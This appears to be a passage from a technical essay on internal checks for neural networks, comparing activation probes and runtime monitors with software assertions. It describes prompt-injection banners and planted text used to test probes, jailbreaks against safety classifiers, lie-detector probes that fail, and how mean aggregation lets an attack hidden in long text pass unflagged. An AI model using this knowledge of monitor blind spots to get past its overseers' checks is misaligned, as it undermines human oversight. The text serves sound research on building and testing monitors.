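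This is the closest thing in a neural network to a written contract, but each word in the rule refers to a detector that can be wrong. Unlike a violation of Meyer's preconditions or postconditions, a violation of the rule also doesn't show who is at fault, because the user may have asked for the threat or the model may have produced it unprompted.

The tests used invented conversations, 100 showing each kind of misuse and 500 harmless ones on related subjects. On the open model Mistral-7B, the average AUROC was 0.99, and no rule had a false-alarm rate above 2%. A classifier trained on whole categories of misuse had a false-alarm rate of 7% on average and 35% for phishing, so dividing the concepts seems to have helped.

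Other results in the same work are weaker. In a comparison of places to read activations, the chosen method has a false-alarm rate of 14% for online shopping scams and 9% for racism, while the main results give 0% for both. The rules raised false alarms in 8.8% of cases on one collection of everyday conversations and 0.8% on another. GPT-4.1 also wrote both the training texts and the misuse conversations, so the detectors were tested on misuse written in a style similar to their training data.

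### How errors combine

Joining two concepts with AND lowers the false-alarm rate, but by how much depends on the conversation. Suppose that the threat detector and the tax detector each find 95% of the conversations that contain their element, and that each also fires in 5% of the conversations that don't. Suppose too that their errors are independent. The tax-scam rule then fires as follows:

| The conversation contains | Calculation | Chance that the rule fires |
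|---|---|---|
| a threat and tax | 0.95 × 0.95 | 90.25% |
| tax only | 0.05 × 0.95 | 4.75% |
| a threat only | 0.95 × 0.05 | 4.75% |
| neither | 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.25% |

In a conversation about neither tax nor threats, the rule gives a false alarm a twentieth as often as one detector would. But an accountant's ordinary questions about tax already satisfy the tax half of the rule, so the false-alarm rate on them is almost that of the threat detector alone. Nearly all of an accountancy firm's traffic would be of this kind. The rule also misses almost 10% of real scams, about twice the rate at which either detector misses its own element.

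OR has the opposite effect. An ordinary request to write a newsletter contains the first element of the phishing rule and none of the other three. With the same assumed rates, it would raise a false alarm with probability 0.95 × (1 − 0.95³), or about 14%.

The independence assumption is probably wrong, because one network computes all the probabilities from the same activations. If we don't assume independence, the tax-scam rule could detect between 90% and 95% of scams, and its false-alarm rate on conversations about neither subject could be between 0% and 5%. An engineer therefore has to measure the error rates of the whole rule on traffic like the company's own.

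### Neurons, directions and learned features

A rule also depends on what someone chooses to treat as the variable. The simplest choice is a single neuron, and a check can then test whether the neuron's activation is above some value, as in the rules that Prophecy finds. This works well only if the neuron responds to one concept.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. Concept A changes their activations by (1, 1), and concept B changes them by (1, −1). The first neuron rises for both, so it alone can't distinguish them. But A raises the sum of the two activations by 2 without changing their difference, and B raises the difference by 2 without changing the sum. The sum and the difference are both weighted sums of the activations, and the weights define a direction, as do the weights of a simple probe. Another common way to find a direction is to subtract the average activations over examples without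 the concept from the average over examples with it.

A third option is a feature learned without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. People then name a direction by looking at the texts that activate it. Rozenfeld and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation and may never produce a feature for the concept named in a policy. McKenzie and colleagues chose probes partly because other researchers had found such features unreliable for monitoring.

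Two recent studies challenge the view, held by many researchers, that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, as the first neuron in the example does. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

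If these findings hold widely, people could interpret many of the ranges and on/off patterns that earlier methods inferred, and delete the silly ones as they would delete q ≥ 1. It would be sensible to use a separate range for each sign. But a neuron with one role may share that role with hundreds of others, and there may be no neuron for "high-stakes". Someone who starts from a written policy will often still need a fitted direction, because fitting starts from the concept and searches for a combination of neurons that goes with it.

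### Does a probe read the concept it is named after?

A fitted direction takes its name from the labels somebody gave the training examples. The fitting procedure identifies the concept only by those labels, so it may find a direction for something else that correlates with them in the training data. This is called shortcut learning. Daikon's condition q ≥ 1 has the same fault, because it held on every recorded run for the wrong reason.

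*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes a deliberate example, in which each handwritten digit had its own texture in the training images. Probes then classified 98.7% of new digits correctly when they had the usual texture. When the texture belonged to another digit, the probes classified only 0.5% correctly and nearly always output that other digit instead.

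The same thing can happen by accident with harmful requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, taking each kind from a different public dataset. Accuracy was at least 98% on held-out requests from the same datasets but fell sharply on requests from new ones. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B that had scored 99.4% flagged only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard collection, and 5.4% of a new set of harmless requests. Because the probe flagged harmless requests more often than harmful ones, a badly placed threshold is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

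The training data may offer a simpler explanation. The harmful examples came from the ForbiddenQuestions dataset and the harmless ones from Alpaca, which consists largely of instructions. A probe could do well on this data by telling questions from instructions. It would then tend to label HarmBench prompts as harmless, because most of them are instructions.

Three more experiments support this kind of explanation. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually reached over 95% accuracy on the original datasets, so the probes could have scored well there without detecting harmfulness. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words but keep the sentence pattern, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the requests to change the pattern as well,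 that range rose to 83% to 100%. Finally, when harmless requests contained alarming words, as in asking how to kill a Python process, the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of them.

Yet when Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether requests were harmful, at least 96.5% of the answers were correct on every dataset they tried. The networks could evidently distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the probes had learned to detect something else.

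Wang and colleagues' conclusion that such shortcuts are inherent in probing seems too strong. In their training data, the source of a request perfectly predicted its label. McKenzie and colleagues instead had one model write both kinds of request in many styles and then removed giveaway words, and their probes transferred much better, though not perfectly, as the emergency exit example showed. The GAVEL detectors, trained on English texts, also detected 86% to 98% of misuse in Spanish and Mandarin on the four rules tested, which English trigger words can't explain.

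### Controls that change one thing

A very high AUROC doesn't settle the question either. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. They pasted banners with malicious instructions onto website screenshots and fitted a probe to activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads images and text. The probe separated attacked screenshots from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998.

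They then kept the banner's position, colour and font and changed only what was on it:

| Banner | AUROC against clean screenshots | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe ranked gibberish as high as an attack, so the 0.998 mostly reflects the presence of a banner with text in that style. The probe may still be somewhat sensitive to meaning, because the malicious banner outscored the harmless instruction in 18 of 20 pairs. Li and colleagues don't claim that the probe is insensitive to content, and 20 test cases of each kind are too few to be sure.

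An earlier control had looked reassuring because the probe hardly responded to harmless banners, but those banners also differed from the attack in colour, length and tone. A control has to match the attack in everything except the property the check is named after.

The same study put malicious text into the page's code and into the results of the agent's tools. A classifier that used four simple numbers, including how much longer the input was than its clean version, scored 1.000 on these inputs, while the probe scored 0.705 and 0.771. The classifier's perfect score was an artefact, because adding text always made the input longer. This test therefore couldn't establish that any detector recognised malicious content.

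A common control is to shuffle the labels. Li and colleagues refitted their probe to random labels, and it still separated the training examples perfectly, which isn't surprising with 107,520 numbers per example. On new examples with the true labels, its AUROC was 0.492, about chance. This shows that the original 0.998 didn't come from memorising examples. But a probe that relied on the banner as a shortcut would also pass this test, because the banner goes with the true label.

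Comparing a probe with random directions is also useful. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a probe carried over from another task reached an AUROC of 0.98 at one layer and 0.53 at another. The AUROCs of random directions also varied widely, so the 0.98 was weak evidence that the probe had found the intended concept.

Even several good controls can miss a shortcut. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a probe that scored almost perfectly on three tests designed to expose confusion with other concepts. The next test placed the honest reply and the lie after the same instruction to play a character who holds false beliefs, and the AUROC fell to 0.171. A value that far below 0.5 means the probe usually scored the honest reply as more deceptive than the lie. Another probe, fitted to examples chosen to break such associations, stayed at 0.900 or above on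 all three models tested. Better examples can therefore keep a probe from relying on shortcuts, at least those that someone has thought of.

Sometimes a probe detects its concept correctly, but its name overstates what it detects. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that probes on five models recognised whether the experimenters had injected an error, with an AUROC of about 0.99. But the probes' scores were no better than chance at predicting whether that error would make the final answer wrong. It would be fair to name a check built on such a probe "contains an error", but not "will answer wrongly".

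A more powerful probe doesn't remove these doubts. A weighted sum can recover only what the activations already encode in a simple form, as *Grounding Probes* (2026) explains. A probe with several layers can compute the concept itself, so its success reveals less about what the network represents. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the opposite worry, that a probe can be too weak to find information that is there. For a working check, it hardly matters whether the network or the probe computes the concept, as long as the result is right on the inputs the check receives.

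### Can activations add anything to the text?

Even a valid probe faces a more basic objection. For a given network, the input fixes the activations, so a monitor that has the whole input gains no further information from them. Let *x* be the input, *a* = *f*(*x*) the activations and *y* the outcome to predict. Then

P(*y* | *x*, *a*) = P(*y* | *x*).

The equation holds for any outcome, such as the stakes of a request or what the model will do next. The monitor must have everything the model read, including any hidden instructions from the company, and the network must draw no random numbers while computing the activations. The activations also keep most of the input. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) calls stored activations a functionally lossless copy of what the user typed.

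But the equation doesn't account for the work of extracting an answer. The number 8,633 determines its own prime factors, so learning that they are 89 and 97 adds no information. Knowing the factors still saves a lot of work for anyone who wants to check whether the smallest is below 90. Similarly, a network may turn a long request into activations whose weighted sum can be used to estimate the stakes, although no weighted sum of the request's word counts could.

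V-information measures only the information that a given family of decoders can use. Processing can increase V-information, though it can't increase ordinary information, and a probe that uses little compute depends on that increase.

The size of the benefit depends on the property. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes with classifiers that used only prompt features. Activations added about 3 percentage points at most when predicting whether an answer would be correct, a difference within the noise. They added 7.4 points when predicting whether a model would refuse a question or make up an answer. Refusing is a decision that the network computes, so it makes sense that its activations help more with that prediction. Similarly, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that for some tasks, descriptions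 generated from activations added nothing to what another model could get from the input text.

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether the original activations matter or whether the same model can just read the text again. The study gave four models stories from an online forum in which the writers asked if they had done wrong, along with a hint from the user about the answer. After the model replied, a monitor predicted whether the reply would have been different without the hint. The monitor was a small set of extra weights that switched on only after the reply and worked from the model's stored computations.

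Some monitors had the original computations. Others had computations from a second reading, in which the same model processed a paraphrase, the same text in another format, or the same text after an added instruction. Another baseline used only how strongly the model had preferred its answer to the alternative. The AUROCs were:

| What the monitor used | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
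|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original computations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same text, new format | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same text, added instruction | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Strength of preference only | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The original computations gained at most 0.014 over the strongest of the second readings. For the smaller Gemma model, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The gain was often larger on stories where paraphrasing changed whether the hint had made a difference. On those stories, the strength of preference was a much poorer guide, and its AUROC fell by as much as 0.275.

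This is a demanding comparison because every second reading also ran the text through the same model. The small gain therefore means only that a fresh set of activations is nearly as good as the original set, not that activations are nearly useless. A company could produce a fresh set whenever it wanted, but it would have to run all the text through the model twice.

For the assistant with a reviewer, a careful reader could judge the stakes of a request from its text alone. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes did this less well than the largest language models. But the assistant's model has already processed the request, and a probe can reuse the resulting activations with roughly a millionth of the computation that a separate language model would need.

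## How many faults have internal checks found in ordinary software?

A probe that measures its concept accurately is useful only if it raises an alarm when something has gone wrong. Researchers have measured how often internal checks do this in ordinary programs, and found that they do it less often than the usual advice about assertions suggests. The most informative study used programs with known faults, so researchers could count both the faults people found and those they missed.

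### Twenty known faults

For *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (1990), Leveson, Cha and colleagues hired 24 graduate students to add checks to eight programs, which different programmers had written from one specification for an earlier experiment. Each program used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students first designed checks from the specification alone. Then each received one program, read its code and added checks to it.

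The programs contained 20 known faults, and the students found 12 of them. They found six by reading the code, before any check had run, and the checks found the other six, or 30% of the known faults. About three people worked on each program, so one person's checks would usually have found fewer.

Only 34 checks were effective, fewer than 1.5 per student. Just four of those were based on the specification alone, and most came from students who had seen how the program worked. The students also differed greatly in how well they designed checks.

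Two predictions for neural networks follow. First, a check written from a policy by someone who doesn't know how the network processes requests should catch few faults. Second, much of the benefit the students got came from faults they noticed while reading, and that benefit should be missing for networks because nobody can yet spot a mistake by reading a network's weights. The evidence for the first prediction is indirect. Xiao and colleagues had to search through combinations of layers to find ones that gave good warnings, which suggests that choosing layers without looking at the network would work less well.

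### Why checks missed faults

Some checks tested the wrong property, like the loop invariant in the mistyped division program, which stayed true while the result was wrong.

Other checks tested a suitable property in the wrong place. Suppose a program corrects a distance for the curvature of the earth, and the correction is faulty. A check that the distance is plausible will miss the fault if it comes one line before the correction, or if it sits in a branch that the faulty runs never enter. For a network, the corresponding choice is which layer and token to read.

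A third group of checks reused the faulty code. For example, a program might test whether two points are within 10 kilometres of each other using a distance function that ignores height. If a programmer adds a check that recomputes the distance with the same function and compares the two values, they will always match, so the check will pass even when the distance is wrong.

### Alarms without a fault

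Some checks raised alarms even though both the check and the program were correct, because the two computed the same quantity in different ways and rounded it differently. In the usual 64-bit format, for example, adding 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so an assertion that the sum equals 0.3 fails.

The usual remedy is to accept any difference below some tolerance, such as a billionth. But the programmer has to choose the tolerance, and one that is too large will hide real errors. So even conditions on declared variables sometimes need something like a threshold.

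A probe's score also depends on rounding. If a company moves its model to different hardware or stores the activations with fewer digits, a request that scored just below the threshold may score just above it. This prediction comes from the arithmetic rather than from measurement. The effect should matter only for requests very close to the threshold, and misread requests probably cause many more false alarms.

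### Faults that voting had missed

The strongest result in favour of internal checks came from a comparison with voting. In voting, several programs written separately from one specification run on the same input, and a difference between their answers reveals a fault. The earlier experiment had compared 28 versions this way on a million random inputs. The students' checks found six faults that the voting comparison had missed.

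Leveson and colleagues attributed this to the fact that voting compares only final results, while a check inside the program can test intermediate values. Suppose a program computes an angle as 40 degrees when it should be 50, then tests only whether the angle is below 90. The answer is "yes" either way, so every version agrees, but a check on the angle itself would detect the error. The fault is harmless on this input, but it would produce a wrong answer if the true angle were 95 and the program computed 85.

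Voting on the intermediate values wouldn't work, because separately written programs may not compute the same ones. Requiring them to would leave little reason to write several versions. Two separately trained networks have the same problem, because the 1,203rd number at layer 17 in one may be unrelated to the 1,203rd in the other.

The prediction is that internal checks should find some problems that comparing finished answers would miss. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* offers some support, since its probes detected errors that did not always make the final answer wrong. An alarm about such an error helps an engineer looking for faults before release, as it did at Microsoft, but a reviewer who has to read every stopped answer may consider it a false alarm.

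### A check that made the program's mistakes

Unlike the others, one participant rewrote the whole program as a check, so that the software could compare the two versions' answers. In 67 of 80 failures, the new version failed in exactly the same way as the original, so the comparison could reveal at most the other 13, or 16%.

If the two versions had failed independently, they would very rarely have failed on the same input. If each gave a wrong answer on one input in 10,000, both would be wrong on only one in 100 million. But two people who work from the same specification tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of it. Writing new code therefore avoids copied mistakes but not those that come from the problem itself.

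A check on a neural network shares much more with what it checks than this student's program did. It reads the network's activations, and engineers often build it from the network's training data, so it may share the network's errors. If the network represents a dangerous request in the same way as a harmless one, no rule applied to those activations can tell them apart. The network and the check may also both learn a misleading pattern from the training data.

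This, too, is a prediction, and the neural evidence is mixed. The check built by Xiao and colleagues missed about 39% of wrong answers on average. In each miss, at least half of the layers it consulted did not contradict the wrong answer, which looks like shared error. But the probes that Wang and colleagues studied made mistakes of their own, on requests that the models themselves nearly always judged correctly.

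Sharing can also distort the measurement. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test examples of McKenzie and colleagues, so the true detection rate of their probes could be lower than reported. Similarly, comparing the original program with the student's rewritten one would have made the original look more reliable than it was.

The added checks also introduced new faults into the programs. Code inside a check can divide by zero, read beyond the end of a list or change a variable that the program needs. Rosenblum designed his assertion tool for C to reject assignments inside an assertion, but an assertion could still call a function that changed the program's state. A probe should cause fewer of these faults because it only reads the activations, so the network computes the same answer with or without it. Ranger is an exception because it changes some of the values it checks.

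### From planted faults to real projects

Checks tend to perform better in tests when researchers plant the faults, often by changing one symbol in a working program, such as ≤ to <. In one experiment of this kind by Shrestha and Rutherford, Java's built-in error detection found 11% of the faults and added assertions found another 53%. But a changed symbol may be easier to detect than a misunderstanding of the specification. Most tests of neural checks also use violations created for the test, including the misuse conversations that GPT-4.1 wrote for GAVEL, so detection rates will probably be lower on real traffic.

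Rosenblum recorded real faults in a program of about 12,000 lines. He wrote half of it, with 116 assertions, and a colleague wrote the other half with none. After the first release to other people in their company, they found 19 faults. Assertions revealed eight of these, and Rosenblum judged that assertions he had not written could have caught six more. A separate memory-checking tool revealed another two, and the last three needed kinds of assertion that his tool did not support.

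Ten of the faults were in the half with assertions and nine in the half without. Rosenblum found no clear connection between the location of a fault and the location of the assertion that revealed it. An assertion can detect bad data that came from elsewhere, so it may help to find faults without reducing the number in its own part of the program. The near-equal split comes from one system and two programmers, so it is weak evidence about anything else.

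Larger studies have tested whether code with more assertions has fewer bugs. Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Ball (2006), in *Assessing the Relationship between Software Assertions and Code Quality*, examined two components at Microsoft whose developers used assertions systematically. Relative to their size, files with more assertions had fewer faults, and assertions had found a large percentage of the faults in the bug database. According to Microsoft's *Exploding Software-Engineering Myths*, the company synchronized its bug records with versions of the source code, which made it fairly easy to trace a fault to the lines responsible.

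In 2015, Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues studied a much bigger sample in *Assert Use in GitHub Projects*. They started with the 100 most popular C and C++ projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and dropped those to which developers had added fewer than ten assertions. This left 69 projects with 35 million lines of code. They counted a change as a bug fix if its description contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "fault". Then they estimated how the number of assertions added to a function related to bug fixes in it, allowing for how much code people had added and how many developers had worked on it.

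Each additional assertion was associated with about 8% lower odds of a bug. This result was highly statistically significant, but even a tiny effect can reach that level in a dataset of 909,421 functions and similar units. Casalnuovo and colleagues reported that assertions explained about 1% of the variation, but the figures in their analysis give 0.08%.

### The result that changed sign

The same team later discovered a mistake in its software. The software identified the function a change belonged to from a line that the version-control program prints above each change. For a new function, that line often named the function before it, and for a new file, it named none. The software had therefore assigned many assertions to the wrong function or left them out of the count.

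Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Replication of Assert Use in GitHub Projects*, with a better tool and a better way of recognising bug fixes. The share of functions found to contain assertions rose from 4.6% to 7.6%. The association with bugs reversed, and each assertion was now associated with about 3% higher odds of a bug. The researchers considered this effect too small to be meaningful and concluded that they had no evidence that assertions outside test code affect defects in general.

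Kochhar and Lo (2017), in *Revisiting assert use in GitHub projects*, had meanwhile found support for the original result in 185 Java projects, where the first assertion in a function was associated with about 3% fewer bugs. But they collected their data with the same version-control command as the 2015 study. If that command misplaced assertions in Java too, the agreement between the two studies is weak evidence for the result. The student's rewritten program also used the command, so it was likely to agree with the original study even if that study was wrong.

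Counsell, Hall and colleagues, in *Assert Use and Defectiveness in Industrial Code*, looked at two telecommunications systems and found no consistent pattern. The share of methods (Java's name for functions) with a defect was:

| | No assertion | One assertion | Several assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 8.7% of 9,272 | 7.5% of 788 | 10.8% of 444 |
| Second system | 11.2% of 10,449 | 14.3% of 1,197 | 12.2% of 392 |

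These methods were in test code, where an assertion usually states the expected result of a test. The GitHub studies excluded test code because assertions serve a different purpose there, so the table is only indirect evidence about checks inside a working program.

### What a correlation leaves open

Even a strong correlation would not have shown that assertions prevent bugs. Developers who added assertions to a function had usually made more of the changes to it, and had more experience with it, than developers who added none. This still held after the software was corrected. These more experienced developers might write better code with or without assertions, and the analysis of bugs did not account for this.

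Bugs can also lead developers to add assertions. Casalnuovo and colleagues read 96 changes to Linux and the database MySQL that added assertions and that their software had marked as bug fixes. In 48 of them, the developers had added an assertion to support the fix, for instance to make sure that a program would not read past the end of a buffer again. The function then had both a bug and an assertion in its history, but the bug came first.

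Bug counts are also hard to interpret because assertions affect how many bugs are recorded. An assertion that exposes a bug can add a bug fix to the record. But if it fails on the developer's own machine, the developer may fix the bug before anyone else sees the code, and the bug is never recorded. Useful assertions could therefore be associated with more recorded bugs or fewer, depending on which happens more often.

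A correlation can still help someone guess which files will have bugs. To measure the effect of adding assertions, researchers would need to add them to randomly chosen programs and leave others unchanged, or start with known faults, as Leveson and colleagues did.

The same caution should apply to companies that install internal checks in their models. If companies with more probes have fewer incidents, they may simply be more careful in other ways. The better experiment is fairly easy to run on neural networks, because an engineer can store the activations from a set of labelled requests and try any number of checks on the same cases.

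### More checks, or different ones

In the 2015 data, adding more assertions to functions that already had both an assertion and a bug made almost no difference. That result deserves little weight because it comes from the faulty tool. But Casalnuovo and colleagues also cite an experiment by Baudry and others in which assertions made faults easier to locate only up to a limit, after which the quality of the assertions mattered more than their number.

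Shared errors would produce such a limit. Suppose two checks each detect 60% of violations. If their misses are independent, both miss only 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so together they detect 84%. If they always miss the same violations, together they still detect only 60%. Similarly, ten probes fitted to the same activations with the same examples may do little better than one. The search by Xiao and colleagues is partly consistent with this, since using every layer was not always best, but it doesn't show how much the errors of separate probes overlap.

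How well checks work also depends on the program. Van der Meulen, Strigini and Revilla (2005), in *On the effectiveness of run-time checks*, tested checks on thousands of programs that contestants had written for the same programming problems. The checks were most effective on unreliable programs and helped the more reliable ones relatively little. One plausible reason is that careful programmers have already removed the faults that a simple check would catch.

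If this carries over, a check's detection rate should fall as the network it monitors improves, even if the check stays the same. Xiao and colleagues provide slight evidence for this, since their highest detection rate came from a network that was often wrong. But their networks also differed in design and in the images they classified. A proper test would apply the same kind of check to successive versions of one model, using a new set of mistakes from each version.

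## At which layer, token and moment should a property hold?

In the experiment by Leveson and colleagues, some checks missed faults because students tested a suitable property in the wrong place. Testing a property at a point where it does not have to hold yet causes false alarms. Anyone adding an internal check to a language model has to avoid both mistakes when choosing a layer, a token and a moment in the conversation.

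### When an invariant may be false

Suppose a program represents a bank account by a list of deposits, a list of withdrawals and a balance. The invariant is

balance = total deposits − total withdrawals.

*Class invariants* (Meyer, 2016) uses this example to explain when such a condition must hold. Suppose the deposits total 100, the withdrawals total 30 and the balance is 70, and the customer takes out 10. The program sets the balance to 60 and then adds 10 to the list of withdrawals. Between these two steps the balance is 60 but the lists still give 70, so the invariant is briefly false, like the loop invariant partway through a pass of the division program. The invariant would also be briefly false if the program updated the list first.

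Meyer therefore requires the invariant to hold only in "stable states", when other parts of the program can use the account. He compares this to a shared office kitchen, where people may make a mess while they cook but must leave it clean for the next person. EiffelStudio, a programming environment for the language Eiffel, follows the same rule. It tests the invariant when a call reaches an object from outside, but not when an operation calls a helper within its own object.

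This goes wrong if an operation calls another object before it has finished. Suppose the withdrawal operation changes the balance and then calls another object to print a receipt, and that object calls the account to read its balance. The second call comes from outside the account, so the check runs in the middle of the withdrawal and fails. The failure is partly justified, because the receipt would show a balance that disagrees with the lists. Meyer considers making every object restore its whole invariant before it calls another, but finds this too strict for many useful programs and settles on a rule that requires only part of the invariant to be restored.

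Other designs place the boundaries elsewhere. *Sound Invariant Checking Using Type Modifiers and Object Capabilities* (2019) compares its own policy, which tests an object after every modification, with others. Under the paper's policy, the withdrawal would raise an alarm unless the program made both changes in one step.

A neural network computes one layer after another, produces a token and starts again. Nobody divided this computation into operations with a beginning and an end, but Meyer's rule still suggests a boundary wherever something outside the network can act on its work. For the assistant with a reviewer, the boundary is the point where the software releases the finished answer. If the software showed the customer each token as the model produced it, every token would be a boundary. Any command that the model sent to another program would also be a boundary.

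### Which layer to read

The check must finish by the boundary, but an engineer still has to decide which activations to read before then. A programmer who writes a withdrawal operation is responsible for restoring the invariant by the end of it. Training doesn't require a property to hold at any particular layer, so engineers search for the layer where a probe works best.

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tested probes at every layer of seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. The probes had to tell true statements from false ones, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" from the same sentence ending in "Marine Corps". At the first layer, the AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.60. It peaked between 64% and 80% of the way through the network and then fell again. Reading the best layer instead of the last raised the AUROC by 0.018 in the largest model and by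 up to 0.085 in the smaller ones. The late decline may occur because the last layers mainly prepare the choice of the next token.

This is only a rule of thumb. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) tested a different kind of detector at several layers of three models. The usual choice, a layer somewhat past the middle, was the best of the layers tested on two models. On the third, Gemma-4-26B, it reached an AUROC of 0.828, while layer 12, a shallow one, reached 0.963. The paper describes the benefit of searching for a better layer as small, but the difference on Gemma-4-26B is large.

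The layer should be chosen on data separate from the test set, because the layer that scores best out of 80 on a test set may do so partly by chance. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses it on the training set. For each layer, it repeatedly fits a probe to four-fifths of the training examples and scores it on the rest. It then picks the layer with the highest average score, or the earliest such layer if layers tie.

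An engineer can also avoid the choice by reading every layer. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), probes predicted whether a request required a tool such as a search engine. On all six models, the AUROC of a probe on all the layers was 0.024 to 0.033 higher than that of the better of two single-layer probes, one on the middle layer and one on the last. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). A probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of recorded attacks, and probes on fewer layers missed more.

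Reading more layers means fitting more weights. Wu and Wei compared a probe that reads every layer and scores every token with one that reads a single layer at the last token. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the larger probe had 100,352 weights and the smaller one 3,584. With 32 labelled examples, the smaller probe had a higher AUROC on every model, by as much as 0.28. The larger probe did better only at 10,000 to 32,000 examples. A company with a few hundred human-labelled requests would do better with one well-chosen layer.

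A probe can also read from different points within a layer. A layer first gathers information from earlier tokens (attention), then processes each token by itself (the MLP), and adds both results to a running vector. Most probes read the running vector. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports consistently better results from probing the separate outputs of attention or the MLP.

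### What a finite run can settle

Choosing too early a token limits a check more strictly than choosing too early a layer. The two sentences about Bruce Darnell are identical up to "United States". A model computes each token's activations only from that token and the ones before it, so the activations are also identical up to that point. No probe on any layer can distinguish the false sentence from the true one there, so the check should return "not yet known".

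Runtime verification has a theory of when a monitor can reach a verdict. Its properties use words such as "always", "never" and "eventually", and apply to runs that may continue forever, such as those of a server with no planned last request. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) gives the usual names for the prefixes, or beginnings of runs, that a monitor may observe. The property is true whatever follows a good prefix and false whatever follows a bad one. After an ugly prefix, no further observation can settle whether the property holds, so the monitor can stop. Many other prefixes leave the property undecided, but later observations could still settle it.

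For the assistant with a reviewer, this gives:

| Property | Can a finite run refute it? | Can a finite run confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| The software never releases a high-stakes answer before review | yes, by one such release | no |
| A reviewer eventually sees this request | no | yes, by the review |
| A reviewer sees this request before the answer goes out | yes, if the answer goes first | yes, if the review comes first |
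| Every high-stakes request eventually gets a review | no | no |

A monitor can never confirm or refute the last property, because a request that has waited a month may still get its review, and a perfect record today doesn't cover tomorrow's requests. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives a similar example, a drone that must arrive at its destination and leave again infinitely often. Adding a deadline makes the review policy refutable. If every high-stakes request must get a review within four hours, one late review refutes the property.

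Known facts about a system can also let a monitor reach a verdict early. In an example from Bollig, a system is known to produce either one error or one success signal, never both. Once a monitor observes the success signal, it can confirm that no error will ever occur. Similarly, once a conversation has closed, a monitor can confirm that the software released no unreviewed answer in it.

Some monitors also give a provisional verdict on an undecided property. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a version that returns "presumably true" for a "never" property that nothing has yet violated and "presumably false" for an "eventually" property that nothing has yet satisfied.

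All of this assumes that the monitor has an accurate record of what has happened so far. If a probe misclassifies a harmless request as high-stakes, the monitor will reach a permanent, incorrect verdict.

### One score from many tokens

A probe that reads every token produces a score for each one, but the check compares a single number with its threshold. The rule for combining the scores serves the same function as "never" or "eventually". Taking the maximum checks a "never", because no token scores above the threshold exactly when the highest score is not above it.

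Let s[1] to s[n] be the scores before the probe squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1, so that they can be negative. Four common rules are:

```
mean                        (s[1] + s[2] + ... + s[n]) / n
exponential moving average  e[0] = 0,  e[j] = α·s[j] + (1 − α)·e[j−1];
                            take the largest e[j]
maximum                     the largest s[j]
maximum of rolling means    the largest (s[j−w+1] + ... + s[j]) / w
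```

An exponential moving average gives the newest token a weight of α and reduces the weight of earlier tokens as new ones arrive. A rolling mean averages over a window of w consecutive tokens.

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, of which 20 score 3 and the other 980 score −1. The 20 might stand together, as in a dangerous request pasted into a long document, or 50 tokens apart, as alarming words might in a harmless one. With α = 0.5 and w = 10, the results are:

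| Rule | 20 tokens together | 20 tokens apart |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| Exponential moving average | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Maximum | 3 | 3 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 3 | −0.6 |

With a threshold of 0, the mean passes both texts, while the maximum and the moving average flag both. Only the rolling means separate them. The mean would exceed 0 only if more than a quarter of the tokens scored 3, so an attack in a longer text would have to be proportionally longer for the mean to flag it.

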